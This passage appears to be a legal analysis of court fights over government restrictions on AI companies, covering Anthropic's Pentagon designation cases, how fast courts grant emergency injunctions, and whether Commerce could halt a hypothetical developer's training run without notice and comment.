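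Some commentators took her side. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat. On October 13 Anthropic petitioned for rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court (en banc). It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A request for Supreme Court review would normally come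 after the full court has answered.

### Why the two courts reached different results

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252: the risk must come from an "adversary" | § 4713: the risk may come from "any person" |
| Forum | One trial judge, after a hearing | Three appeals judges, who decided the stay motion on written papers |
| Government action | One designation, the President's ban across agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Exclusion from the Department's own supply chain |
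| Emergency ruling | Injunction 17 days after filing | Stay refused 30 days after filing |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, after 171 days | For the government, after 200 days |
| Effect on the military | The Department could still stop using Claude | The judges thought a stay would prolong its use in wartime |

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is hard to describe as an adversary, the term in that definition, but it is still "any person", the term in the other statute. The choice of statute could matter just as much to a halted developer, and officials who expect a lawsuit will look for the statute with the broadest wording.

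The government actions before the two courts also differed in reach. Unlike the bans before Judge Lin, the exclusion before the Washington court left contractors free to use Claude in work for other customers. The appeals judges quoted Amodei's statement that the exclusion would not affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers. By April 8, Judge Lin's injunction was already protecting the company from the wider bans. The appeals judges did not give that as a reason, but it may have made the remaining harm look smaller.

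Lee and colleagues described the records before the two courts as substantially the same. Both contained Michael's memorandum and Hegseth's angry post. Judge Lin saw the rationale as written after the fact and found signs of bad faith. The majority in Washington saw Anthropic as a supplier that had refused a term the military considered essential. It could also rely on the fact that Hegseth later reaffirmed his decision after receiving Anthropic's response.

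The courts did disagree about retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes an extract from the opinion that gives Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on the subject in January 2026. The Department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion, and he gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post. Judge Lin had treated the same insults as evidence of motive. Henderson did not reach the question because she had already found that the statute did not authorize the designation.

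### From a military purchase to a private halt

In Washington, the Department was deciding what to put in its own systems, and a buyer needs little justification for refusing a product. A halt order from Commerce would instead restrict what Harrow may do in its own data center. Suspending the halt would not make any official use Harrow's model or run a military operation with it, so the consideration that weighed most in the April order would be missing.

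Harrow's losses would also be broader. Anthropic kept most of its customers and could go on training and selling Claude, but a halt on a training run would stop Harrow from finishing the model for anyone. The majority's approval of a clean break would be harder to apply, because the Department could turn to another supplier, while Harrow would have no other way to complete its run.

An official could not use Section 4713 to stop private training, because it covers excluding suppliers from government purchasing. Section 4713 also has an express procedure for urgent cases, whereas the one-page order to Harrow cites a general security statute. A judge would first have to find in that general statute both a power to halt training and permission to do so immediately. Commerce would also not get the special deference that judges give military officers in wartime.

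But the danger to the public could be much greater, and the government could not avoid it by refusing to buy anything. A judge who would not make the military accept an unwanted supplier for a few months might be even less willing, on the basis of only a preliminary argument, to let a developer finish a model feared to be dangerous.

The majority's reasoning about opacity would probably help the government most in a halt case. An agency can always say that a developer's assurances about an opaque model are not enough. Judge Lin's answer, that the same is true of every AI company, would help Harrow less, because Commerce would also have a test result from Harrow's own model.

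## How quickly courts have ruled on emergency requests

Anthropic's 17-day wait for an injunction in San Francisco was typical. In eleven federal cases since 2020 in which a challenger won a preliminary injunction or an equivalent stay against a sudden government restriction, the order came nine to 46 days after the suit was filed, with a median of 18. The cases are not a random sample, and companies with weak claims are less likely to sue, so these cases are a better guide to speed than to the odds of winning. The table also includes Anthropic's unsuccessful stay motion in Washington.

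| Case | Government action | Suit | First rulings | Days from suit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat users | App ban announced Sept. 18, 2020 | Aug. 21, 2020 | Injunction Sept. 19 | 29 | Ninth Circuit refused a stay Oct. 26 |
| TikTok | App ban announced Sept. 18, 2020 | Sept. 18, 2020 | Injunction Sept. 27 | 9 | Government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2021 |
| Associated Press | Exclusion from White House events from Feb. 11, 2025 | Feb. 21, 2025 | TRO refused Feb. 24; injunction Apr. 8 | 3; 46 | D.C. Circuit suspended most of the injunction June 6 |
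| Harvard | Loss of student-visa certification May 22, 2025 | May 23, 2025 | TRO May 23; injunction June 20 | 0; 28 | Government appealed a related injunction of June 23, not the TRO |
| Revolution Wind, first order | Aug. 22, 2025 | Sept. 4, 2025 | Injunction Sept. 22 | 18 | None |
| Coastal Virginia | Dec. 22, 2025 | Dec. 23, 2025 | No TRO: motion converted Dec. 28; injunction Jan. 16 | 5; 24 | None |
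| Revolution Wind, second order | Dec. 22, 2025 | Jan. 1, 2026 (new filing) | Injunction Jan. 12 | 11 | None |
| Empire Wind | Dec. 22, 2025 | Jan. 2, 2026 | Injunction Jan. 15 | 13 | None |
| Vineyard Wind | Dec. 22, 2025 | Jan. 15, 2026 | Stay Jan. 27 | 12 | None |
| Sunrise Wind | Dec. 22, 2025 | Jan. 6, 2026 | Injunction Feb. 2 | 27 | None |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Feb. 27, 2026 | Mar. 9, 2026 | Injunction Mar. 26 | 17 | Government appealed Apr. 2; parties paused the appeal |
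| Anthropic, Washington | Mar. 3, 2026 | Mar. 9, 2026 | Stay refused Apr. 8 | 30 | Anthropic lost Sept. 25 and sought rehearing |

### The fastest rulings

Judges move fastest when waiting a few days would make their ruling pointless. On May 22, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's certification to enroll foreign students on visas. Harvard sued the next morning, and Judge Allison Burroughs granted a temporary restraining order within hours, before the government had responded. Thousands of students would otherwise have had to transfer or risk losing their legal status.

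The Commerce Department announced on Friday, September 18, 2020, that WeChat and TikTok would have to leave US app stores that Sunday. WeChat users had sued four weeks earlier over the executive order behind the ban, so their case was nearly ready for a decision. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler granted an injunction on Saturday. She found serious First Amendment questions and little evidence that banning the whole app would address the government's security concerns.

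TikTok sued on the day Commerce announced its ban. Commerce then delayed the ban by a week, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked it on Sunday, September 27, a few hours before the new deadline. He thought the ban probably went beyond what the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows, because the Act does not let the President restrict personal communications or informational materials. Appeals courts can be just as quick when a case starts there. The Fifth Circuit froze the 2021 vaccine-or-test rule for large employers a day after it was published.

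If a developer were ordered to stop training by midnight, the run would already have stopped by the time a judge read the papers, and the developer would be asking to restart it. The judge might therefore feel less pressure to rule that night than if the deadline were still ahead. Courts usually try to preserve the last undisputed state of affairs, though, which here would be a running cluster.

The Associated Press sued on a Friday after the White House began barring its reporters from events because the agency would not adopt the name "Gulf of America". The following Monday, Judge Trevor McFadden refused a TRO because he saw no harm that required action before a fuller hearing. He granted an injunction six weeks later.

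### The offshore wind suspensions

The wind cases are the closest analogy to a halted training run, because the government stopped expensive projects midway on security grounds and relied partly on secret evidence. On August 22, 2025, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Interior Department agency that leases the seabed for energy projects, ordered Revolution Wind to stop building its wind farm off Rhode Island. The project was 80 percent complete, and its developer had invested about $5 billion. The developer said it was losing $2 million a day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, which reproduces the docket.

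Revolution Wind spent 13 days trying to settle the matter before it sued on the morning of September 4. It told the court in its injunction motion that it had sent letters, requested meetings and finally, on September 3, given notice of a lawsuit, without success (Revolution Wind, 2025). Judge Royce Lamberth heard the motion on September 22 and ruled from the bench that day. WorkBoat's *Revolution Wind cleared to restart work* quotes him as finding it obvious that the whole project could collapse if it missed its deadlines.

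On December 22 the Bureau suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other projects, for 90 days with the option to extend. Bloomberg Government's *US Suspends Offshore Wind Leases in New Setback for Industry* (2025) reported that the stated concern was that the turbines might interfere with radar. Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) identified the legal basis as 30 C.F.R. § 585.417, a Bureau regulation, so the agency could at least cite a written power to suspend.

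Dominion Energy, which was building the Coastal Virginia project, sued the next day and asked for a TRO. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it was losing more than $5 million a day on construction ships alone. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Department of the Interior* shows how a decision on a TRO request can be delayed. On December 24, Judge Jamar Walker set a hearing for Monday, December 29. The government filed its opposition on Saturday. On Sunday, the judge canceled the hearing, converted the motion into one for a preliminary injunction, and set a new hearing for January 16. Dominion asked him to reconsider, and he refused the same day.

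The judge wanted to read the classified material first. He called it "critical to evaluating" the request, and the government had estimated that it could supply the material in the week of January 5, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Delays Dominion’s Offshore Wind Suit Awaiting U.S. Data* (2025). At Dominion's claimed rate, the 18 days between the canceled hearing and the new one cost about $90 million. Dominion won its injunction on January 16 and had to post only $100 as security.

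The other developers took longer to sue, but most then waited less for a ruling. Revolution Wind returned to Judge Lamberth on January 1 and got a second injunction 11 days later. Empire Wind, off New York, told the court that it would probably have to abandon its project if work did not resume by January 16. Judge Nichols, who had ruled for TikTok in 2020, granted its injunction on January 15, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum*. Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, was 95 percent complete when it asked for a TRO. Martire (2026) reports in *Vineyard Wind 1 LLC v. United States Department of the Interior* that the first hearing was postponed when the case passed to another judge. Judge Brian Murphy heard the case four days later than planned and suspended the order on January 27.

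Sunrise Wind waited longest, winning its injunction on February 2, six weeks after the order. It had agreed on a briefing schedule with the government. JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) reported that Sunrise Wind had spent $7 billion and that the project was 45 percent complete.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026) compares the judges' reasons, which were similar. The judges found that the orders were probably arbitrary and capricious under the APA. They did not decide whether the offshore leasing statute permitted the orders or whether the developers should have had a hearing first. Several judges noted that the Bureau had stopped construction but let finished turbines keep running, even though the claimed danger came from operating turbines. Judge Murphy called this irrational. The Bureau had also waited about a month after its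 military briefing before acting, and had not shown it was willing to discuss ways of reducing the risk.

The near-identical wording of the five orders also weakened the government's case. Judge Walker said the order did not explain how building the Virginia project in particular threatened national security, according to WVTF's *Federal judge rules Dominion Energy can resume construction on Virginia Beach offshore* (2026). He also found inconsistencies between the secret and public parts of the government's evidence. *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind* (Storrow, 2026) reports that Judge Lamberth suspected the security reason might be a pretext, partly because Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had criticized offshore wind on unrelated grounds. But most of the developers' case did not depend on that suspicion, and many of the rulings expressly avoided it.

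Secret evidence delayed relief but did not prevent it. Bloomberg Government's *Dominion Energy Wins Bid to Resume Wind Project Trump Halted* noted that by the time Dominion won, three judges had seen the undisclosed details and ruled against the government. Two of the judges were Republican appointees.

Harrow AI could use some of this reasoning against its own halt. If Commerce stopped its training run but left an equally capable model on sale, the mismatch would resemble the one with the turbines. But the Bureau had approved every wind project after years of review, including of security risks, so the judges could ask what had changed. Harrow would have no such approval. Commerce would also have acted a day after a test of Harrow's own model, whereas the Bureau waited a month and sent nearly identical one-page orders to everyone.

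### An order served on a Friday evening

Suppose Commerce's order reaches Harrow at 7 p.m. on Friday. Engineers save a copy of the model and stop the run before midnight, because defying the order could bring penalties and would make a poor first impression on a judge. The lawyers work overnight on a complaint, a TRO motion and a draft order. They also need sworn statements from an engineer on the state of the run and from a finance officer estimating the daily losses. Harvard and Dominion each filed within about a day of the government's action, while Vineyard Wind took 24 days to file.

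Harrow files electronically at noon on Saturday. Federal district courts are legally always open for filings, but the lawyers still have to get a judge's attention, usually by calling the clerk's emergency number. Some courts have a duty judge for urgent matters outside working hours, and others rely on whichever judge the clerk can reach. In the wind cases, a judge was usually assigned the same day. Sunrise Wind waited two days because its complaint lacked the parties' full addresses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sunrise Wind LLC v. Burgum* reproduces the clerk's warning that the case would not proceed until the company fixed the error.

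By Saturday evening or Sunday, the judge would probably hold a telephone conference with both sides. The judge could grant a temporary restraining order (TRO) immediately, set a hearing for Monday or Tuesday, or go straight to a preliminary injunction. Courts first answered Harvard's TRO request on the day of filing, the Associated Press's after three days and Dominion's after five. Of the five challengers in the table that asked for a TRO, only Harvard got one before an injunction hearing. The Associated Press, Dominion, Vineyard Wind and Anthropic had to wait for the hearing. In all three cases that rested on a military security assessment, the judge wanted a fuller record first. Harrow's chips would therefore probably be idle on Monday night, even if it has the better legal argument.

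The next delay would be over evidence. If part of the pathogen test is classified, the government has to arrange for the judge to read it privately. In the four wind cases whose dockets record the government handing over such material, it did so six to 20 days after the developer filed. Commerce ran its test on Thursday and could deliver the file much sooner, but it has little reason to hurry while the halt is in force. At the first conference, Harrow's lawyers should ask for a deadline and for permission to show the material to company staff with security clearances. Judge Walker set such a deadline and asked whether the government would share the material with Dominion's cleared representatives.

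Most of the judges ruled on the day of the injunction hearing or within two days of it, so the date of that hearing largely determines how long a developer waits. If Harrow's case took the median 18 days, Harrow would get an injunction on a Wednesday in the third week. If the judge then delayed the injunction for seven days to allow an appeal, as Judge Lin did in March, the run would restart almost four weeks after the halt. If things went very well, Harrow would get a TRO on Sunday and restart the run that night. In the slower cases, the Associated Press waited 46 days for its injunction, and Anthropic waited 30 days in Washington and was refused.

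### How long an early win lasts

A TRO is short-lived, and the government usually cannot appeal one unless it works like a preliminary injunction. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a district judge used a TRO to restore teacher-training grants on March 10, after a group of states sued. The Supreme Court decided that the order was appealable because it worked like a preliminary injunction, and suspended it on April 4, 25 days after it was issued.

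The government can appeal a preliminary injunction at once and ask for a stay in the meantime. In the WeChat case, the Ninth Circuit refused a stay five weeks after the injunction. In the Associated Press case, a D.C. Circuit panel suspended most of the injunction after 59 days, by the votes of Judges Rao and Katsas, who later formed the majority against Anthropic. If the appeals court refuses, the government can apply to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices decide on short written papers, usually without argument and sometimes without giving reasons. The Court granted most of the administration's applications in 2025. In *Trump v. Boyle* that July, it told lower courts that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, so a stay in one halt case could quickly affect the next.

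None of this happened in the wind cases. Burgum promised appeals in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration to Appeal Offshore Wind Farm Rulings* (2026), but the government let every deadline pass. A former Interior Department lawyer told Grist that he would have expected an appeal if the security concern had been real. Politics may also explain the decision. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse had refused to resume talks on a bill to speed up energy permits unless the department accepted the injunctions, and *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind* (Storrow and Brugger, 2026) linked the missed March deadline to those talks. The five injunctions therefore stood without review by an appeals court. An administration that sincerely feared an AI model would probably ask for a stay the same day a court blocked its halt order.

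If an injunction survives, it may decide the matter in practice. Revolution Wind sent its first power to the New England grid in mid-March 2026, two months after its second injunction. The judge in the Sunrise case will not rule until after the final briefs, which are due in December 2026. Harrow could finish a training run lasting a few months well before a court decided whether the halt was lawful. Both sides therefore have reason to fight over the first ruling, and a cautious judge has reason to attach conditions, such as letting the run continue but keeping the finished model off the market.

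*Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, limits how far an injunction can protect people who are not parties to the case. Three district judges had blocked the President's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to do this, because the 1789 statute that gives them their equitable powers covers only the kinds of remedy that courts recognized at the time. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if others benefit incidentally, but may not go further simply because the policy is unlawful.

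This limit matters little to Harrow itself. If Harrow rents its chips from a cloud company and Commerce has ordered that company to cut off the run, the injunction might cover that order too, because Harrow would not have complete relief while it remained in force. But if Commerce had sent the same letter to five developers, Harrow's injunction would ordinarily cover only Harrow. The others could sue separately, bring a class action, or seek a section 705 stay, since the Court in *CASA* did not decide how far courts can go under the APA.

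The wind developers sued separately over nearly identical orders, and even Judge Lamberth's rulings came three weeks apart, for Revolution Wind on January 12 and for Sunrise Wind on February 2. Later plaintiffs benefited somewhat from the earlier cases. Dominion filed the transcript of Judge Lamberth's hearing two days before its own hearing, and Vineyard Wind sent the Massachusetts court the other courts' rulings two days after it sued.

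An agency that loses can also issue a new order. Saving Seafood (2025) reported that the Bureau's deadline to appeal the first Revolution Wind injunction passed on November 21, 2025. The Bureau issued its second order a month later. It had given no real explanation for the first order, and its explanation for the second was classified. Revolution Wind won both times, but the two orders stopped its work for a total of 52 days, which cost about $104 million at its claimed daily loss. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the January injunctions cover only the December orders, and that the judges were unwilling to supervise what the Bureau might do next.

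Harvard also faced new government action within two weeks of winning its TRO. Five days after the TRO, and the day before a hearing, the Department of Homeland Security sent Harvard a new notice giving it 30 days to contest the loss of its certification. On June 4 the President used a different statute to bar new foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard. Judge Burroughs blocked the ban the next day.

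Repeated orders become harder to defend. Judge Lamberth took 18 days to rule on the first Revolution Wind order and 11 to rule on the second, and by then he openly doubted the government's motives. But his objection was that the Bureau had not explained why its new information justified stopping work, and Commerce could supply such an explanation in a second order to Harrow. Harrow would then have to stop its run again and file a new motion.

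## Whether an agency can skip notice and comment

Commerce probably did not have to invite public comments before it ordered Harrow to stop training, because the APA's notice-and-comment section, 5 U.S.C. § 553, covers only rules. Whether Commerce owed Harrow other procedures, such as a hearing, is a separate question. But a ban on all developers training models above some level of capability would be a rule, and the usual comment period and 30-day delay before taking effect would take months. Commerce would need an exception to make the ban binding immediately.

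### Orders that work like rules

Harrow could still argue that the order it received is really a rule, because officials had settled on a general policy about dangerous models and applied it to one company first. This argument is hard to win because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that agencies may generally choose whether to develop policy through rules or case by case. The argument is stronger when the order does not depend on any facts about the company that received it.

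The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) skipped notice and comment when it required large airports to search their workers at random before letting them into secured areas. One of its regulations allowed it to amend an airport's security program after consulting that airport's operator, so it amended all the programs at once and consulted only the operators. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) held for the D.C. Circuit that the amendment was a rule and required notice and comment, because it created new duties for all these airports that TSA could enforce in court. TSA argued that the general public had little to add, but Srinivasan replied that the workers facing searches might have had something useful to say. He left open whether TSA could still use the shorter procedure to adjust one airport's program.

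By the same reasoning, an order based on a test of Harrow's own model looks like an adjudication, while identical letters barring five developers from passing the same threshold look like a rule. Even a single letter can be a rule. In *San Diego Air Sports Center v. FAA* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had violated section 553 when it used a letter to bar parachuting without explaining why the matter was urgent.

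Commerce could shorten the process for a small group of developers. Section 553 does not require a published notice if the agency names everyone subject to the rule and either serves them personally or makes sure they have actual notice. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so this would be practical. But in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) held that actual notice must tell companies as much as a published notice would. The truck makers in that case had only answered officials' questions and had not seen a draft. So Commerce would still have to send the developers the terms of the ban and give them time to respond.

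### The two good-cause exceptions

An agency needs two exceptions to issue a ban that takes effect on publication. Under § 553(b)(B), it may skip notice and comment if it finds for good cause that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding in the rule with a brief statement of reasons. Under § 553(d)(3), it may skip the 30-day delay between publication and the effective date "for good cause found and published with the rule".

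The comment period lets the public influence a rule, whereas the 30-day delay before the rule takes effect gives people time to prepare for it. Some courts therefore demand less from an agency that skips only the delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). These courts ask the agency to weigh the need for speed against fairness to the people who must comply. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit found good cause to skip the delay but not to skip comment. Many other courts treat the two together. Two appeals courts have held that a rule issued without the required delay has no effect for its first 30 days, but if an agency wrongly skips comment, a court can strike down the whole rule.

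An agency with good cause can also skip the 60-day wait that the Congressional Review Act imposes on major rules, which include those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A ban on training the largest models could easily have an effect that large.

The three grounds in § 553(b)(B) are narrower than they sound. As Brown explained in *Mack Trucks*, comment is "unnecessary" only for routine changes that matter little to the industry or the public, so that ground would not cover a halt. Comment is "impracticable" when waiting for it would keep the agency from dealing with an urgent problem. It is "contrary to the public interest" when announcing the rule in advance would do harm, for example by giving companies time to evade it. An agency could defend a halt on either of the last two grounds.

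Agencies often invoke good cause. A Government Accountability Office study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies published about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them. They relied on good cause for 77 percent of those, or about 27 percent of all major rules, and for about the same share of all other rules. Many rules issued this way are minor and probably never reach a court.

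When someone does sue, judges read the good cause exception narrowly. Judge Brown (2014), in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that an agency gets no deference on whether its facts amount to good cause, but gets some deference on the facts themselves and on its expert judgments. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Loper Bright* probably makes this the approach everywhere.

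The second Trump administration has used the good cause exception mainly to remove or postpone rules. On April 9, 2025, the President directed agency heads to rely on it when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. Agencies also cited good cause that year to extend pollution deadlines and to repeal a federal definition of "showerhead". The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar shortcut in 1982, reasoning that the public should have a chance to comment on whether a regulation is defective. An agency halting AI training would have a more conventional justification, since courts most often accept good cause when delay would endanger lives.

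### The military and foreign affairs exception

Officials might prefer to avoid the good-cause question by relying on section 553(a)(1), which excludes a rule to the extent that it involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. Where the exclusion applies, the agency can skip both the comment period and the 30-day delay without showing an emergency.

Almost any rule about advanced AI has something to do with foreign rivals, so a loose reading of the foreign affairs exception would exempt most such rules from notice and comment. Courts have resisted loose readings in immigration cases, where the same problem arises. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the government had to explain what harm public rulemaking would do to foreign relations, not merely say that an asylum rule implicated foreign affairs.

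The administration reads the foreign affairs exception more broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a determination that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. That would include a ban on serving a model to users abroad, but it would include a ban on training in a Texas data center only if officials treated the finished model as something bound to leave the country. The military part of the exception fits a rule about the armed forces' own models better than one about private training. Commerce would probably claim this exception and good cause together, as the government did in a June 2025 rule on immigration penalties. Export controls have a separate exemption from the APA.

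### What courts have accepted as an emergency

The most helpful precedent for the government is probably a case brought by two Saudi pilots. In January 2003, 16 months after the September 11 attacks, the FAA and TSA issued rules without public comment under which the FAA would automatically suspend the license of any pilot TSA identified as a security threat. The two pilots, who lost their licenses, argued that the FAA had no need to hurry because it could already revoke a license immediately.

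Judge Rogers (2004) ruled for the government in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*. She explained that the FAA's existing power to suspend was optional, whereas the new rules made suspension automatic. Given the legitimate fear of further attacks with aircraft, she accepted the agencies' statement that they were acting to prevent "a possible imminent hazard". She did not require them to identify a plot or its timing. An agency that feared the theft of a model would quote this passage. A developer would reply that nobody in 2003 doubted that terrorists could use aircraft as weapons, while experts still disagree about what a particular AI model could do.

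The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more specific evidence when it restricted sightseeing flights in Hawaii in 1994. It required helicopters and planes to stay at least 1,500 feet up and set flotation requirements for helicopters flying over the sea. Its *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* (1994) counted 20 air tour accidents and 24 deaths in three years. The latest accident had happened about three weeks before the rule came out. The FAA had known about the danger since at least 1986, when it studied the industry, but it had spent the intervening years on voluntary programs, advice to operators and inspections, which it said had failed.

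In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Schroeder (1995) found that explanation sufficient. She saw no sign that the agency had skipped comment for any reason other than safety. The FAA had also kept the 30-day delay, and another accident happened two days before the rule took effect.

Later events show the risk of skipping comment. The operators had argued in court that the altitude limit would cause crashes because clouds often sit at or above that height (Medical Xpress, 2009). Johns Hopkins researchers then compared crashes from 1995 to 2008 with those from the previous 14 years. They found that the total fell by 47 percent, but that the rule may have increased the deadliest kind, in which pilots fly into terrain in bad weather, according to AVweb's *Safety Rules Increasing Some Accidents*. The researchers recommended dropping the altitude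 limit. AI developers might be able to give a similar warning, for example that a badly designed threshold would push them to train several smaller models that are harder to monitor.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court accepted an emergency as a reason to skip notice and comment. In November 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services ordered health facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated. Two district courts blocked the rule and two appeals courts refused to reinstate it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. The Supreme Court, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), let the government enforce it. The department had found that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections, hospitalizations and deaths. The Court did not regard the two months the department spent preparing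 the rule as a delay inconsistent with an emergency.

On the same day, the Court blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers because it thought the labor agency had probably exceeded its powers. So an agency facing a real emergency may be allowed to skip the comment period and still lose because no statute authorizes its rule.

### What courts have refused

In *Mack Trucks*, the only emergency was one company's finances. Navistar, a truck maker, had chosen a technology that failed to meet a pollution standard, and it was running out of the credits that let it keep selling its engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quickly issued a rule that allowed manufacturers to sell such engines if they paid a penalty of $1,919 on each. Competitors that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to comply sued. The court canceled the rule, and Brown wrote that the EPA was trying "to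 rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". Courts have occasionally accepted economic emergencies, but those threatened a whole industry or a large public program. An agency would have more trouble justifying an instant halt if it cited the damage AI might do to jobs than if it cited a danger to life.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) failed to justify skipping comment in *Sorenson* because it had not shown how soon the harm would come. The FCC runs a fund that pays for captioned phone calls for people with hearing loss. Sorenson was giving away captioned phones, and costs were rising fast. In January 2013 the FCC restricted the practice without comment, saying that the fund could run short. One commissioner noted that the fund had already paid out $70 million of the $128 million collected for the year. Judge Brown called this possible cause for concern "but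 hardly a crisis". The FCC had not said when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it could not raise contributions or borrow. An agency halting AI training should expect to be asked when a dangerous model would be finished, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, and why it could not use other measures in the meantime.

Agencies sometimes say that they cannot announce a rule in advance because companies would rush to act before it took effect. In the 1970s, courts accepted this argument for oil price controls, since a company can raise its prices overnight. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made the same argument in 1990, when it required pipeline companies to give 30 days' notice before building or replacing facilities. Judge Buckley rejected it in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory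 Commission* (1992). He reasoned that companies plan construction long in advance and that the commission had cited only one case of a pipeline company damaging the environment under the old rules.

AI developers could rush to act before a rule takes effect more easily than pipeline builders, but less easily than sellers raising prices. A company cannot build a data center in a month, but one that already has the chips could start a planned training run early or release a finished model the same day. Commerce would need evidence that developers were likely to do so, such as a company moving up its schedule after hearing about the rule. The Ninth Circuit has twice rejected predictions of a surge in border crossings for lack of evidence. It warned that advance notice of almost any restriction will cause some rush, so agencies could often skip notice and comment if a predicted rush were enough.

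An agency's delay can also defeat its claim of emergency. The Congressional Research Service cites a decision that lists cases in which courts rejected such claims after agencies had waited six to eight months. In the parachuting case, the only known accident was two years old. The Hawaii decision is consistent with these rulings, because the FAA had tried other measures in the meantime and accidents had recently increased.

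### Two threshold rules

Suppose that on March 2 government scientists test a new model and find, to their surprise, that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Two other companies are training similar models and expect to finish in mid-May. On March 10 Commerce publishes a rule, effective immediately, that bars developers from further training any model that passes a set score on the same test until they show that their safeguards work. The rule includes a summary of the test results, the two companies' expected completion dates, and an explanation of why voluntary pauses would not be enough.

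Commerce would probably have good cause to skip notice and comment. Even a hurried rulemaking, with 30 days for comments, two weeks to consider them and a 30-day delay, would end on May 23, after both models were finished. The evidence is specific, the danger is to life, and Commerce acted within eight days.

The rule's breadth would be its weakest point. If it also covered companies that did not plan to start training until the following year, Commerce would have had time to hear from them. A judge might accept the emergency for the two current runs but question why the rule went further. Making the rule temporary would help, but Buckley held in *Tennessee Gas* that an agency cannot skip comment just because a rule is short-lived or modest.

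Now suppose the scientists get the same result in March, but officials discuss it for eight months and Commerce publishes the identical rule in November. Commerce could have proposed the rule in March and finished it by November. A judge could believe that the models were as dangerous as officials claimed and still find that the officials had time to ask for comments. Disagreement between departments would be a weak excuse, and courts have held that a staff shortage alone is not enough.

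Commerce's best response would be to follow the FAA's example in Hawaii. If it had tried voluntary safeguards over the summer and an October test showed that a newer model was much more capable, it could argue that the emergency began in October. Commerce would have to document the failed safeguards and the test result in the rule itself. Without a change like this, the November rule would probably fail.

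### Interim final rules and failed claims of good cause

An agency that skips comment in an emergency often issues an interim final rule, which binds people as soon as it is published but invites comments afterward. The agency is then supposed to respond to the comments and issue a final version, but many interim rules stay in force without one. Interim final rules made up about 15 percent of major rules in the Government Accountability Office study. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found that agencies had issued no final version of 69 percent of interim rules under President Obama and 82 percent in Trump's first term. An interim ban on training could therefore last for years.

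An agency must show good cause even if it calls its rule interim. The EPA was already working on a final version of its engine rule when Mack Trucks sued, but Brown held that this did not make the missing comment period harmless. Otherwise, she wrote, agencies could excuse every error in an interim rule by eventually opening a final one for comment.

An agency's decision to skip comment is harder to challenge once it has issued the final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that comments taken after an interim rule can support the final one, and that the agency does not have to prove it kept an open mind. Courts may also dismiss a challenge to the interim rule as moot once the final rule has replaced it. Sorenson avoided this because the FCC had withheld payments under the interim rule, so canceling that rule could still get the company its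 money. A developer that Commerce had fined for breaking an interim ban might have a similar claim, but one that had obeyed the ban would not. A developer that wants to object to the lack of comment should therefore sue early.

If a challenger shows that the agency wrongly skipped notice and comment, a court will usually cancel the rule. Judges seldom find the error harmless when the agency took no comments at all, because they cannot know what people would have said. In *Mack Trucks*, the D.C. Circuit expedited the case and canceled the EPA's rule 133 days after the agency issued it.

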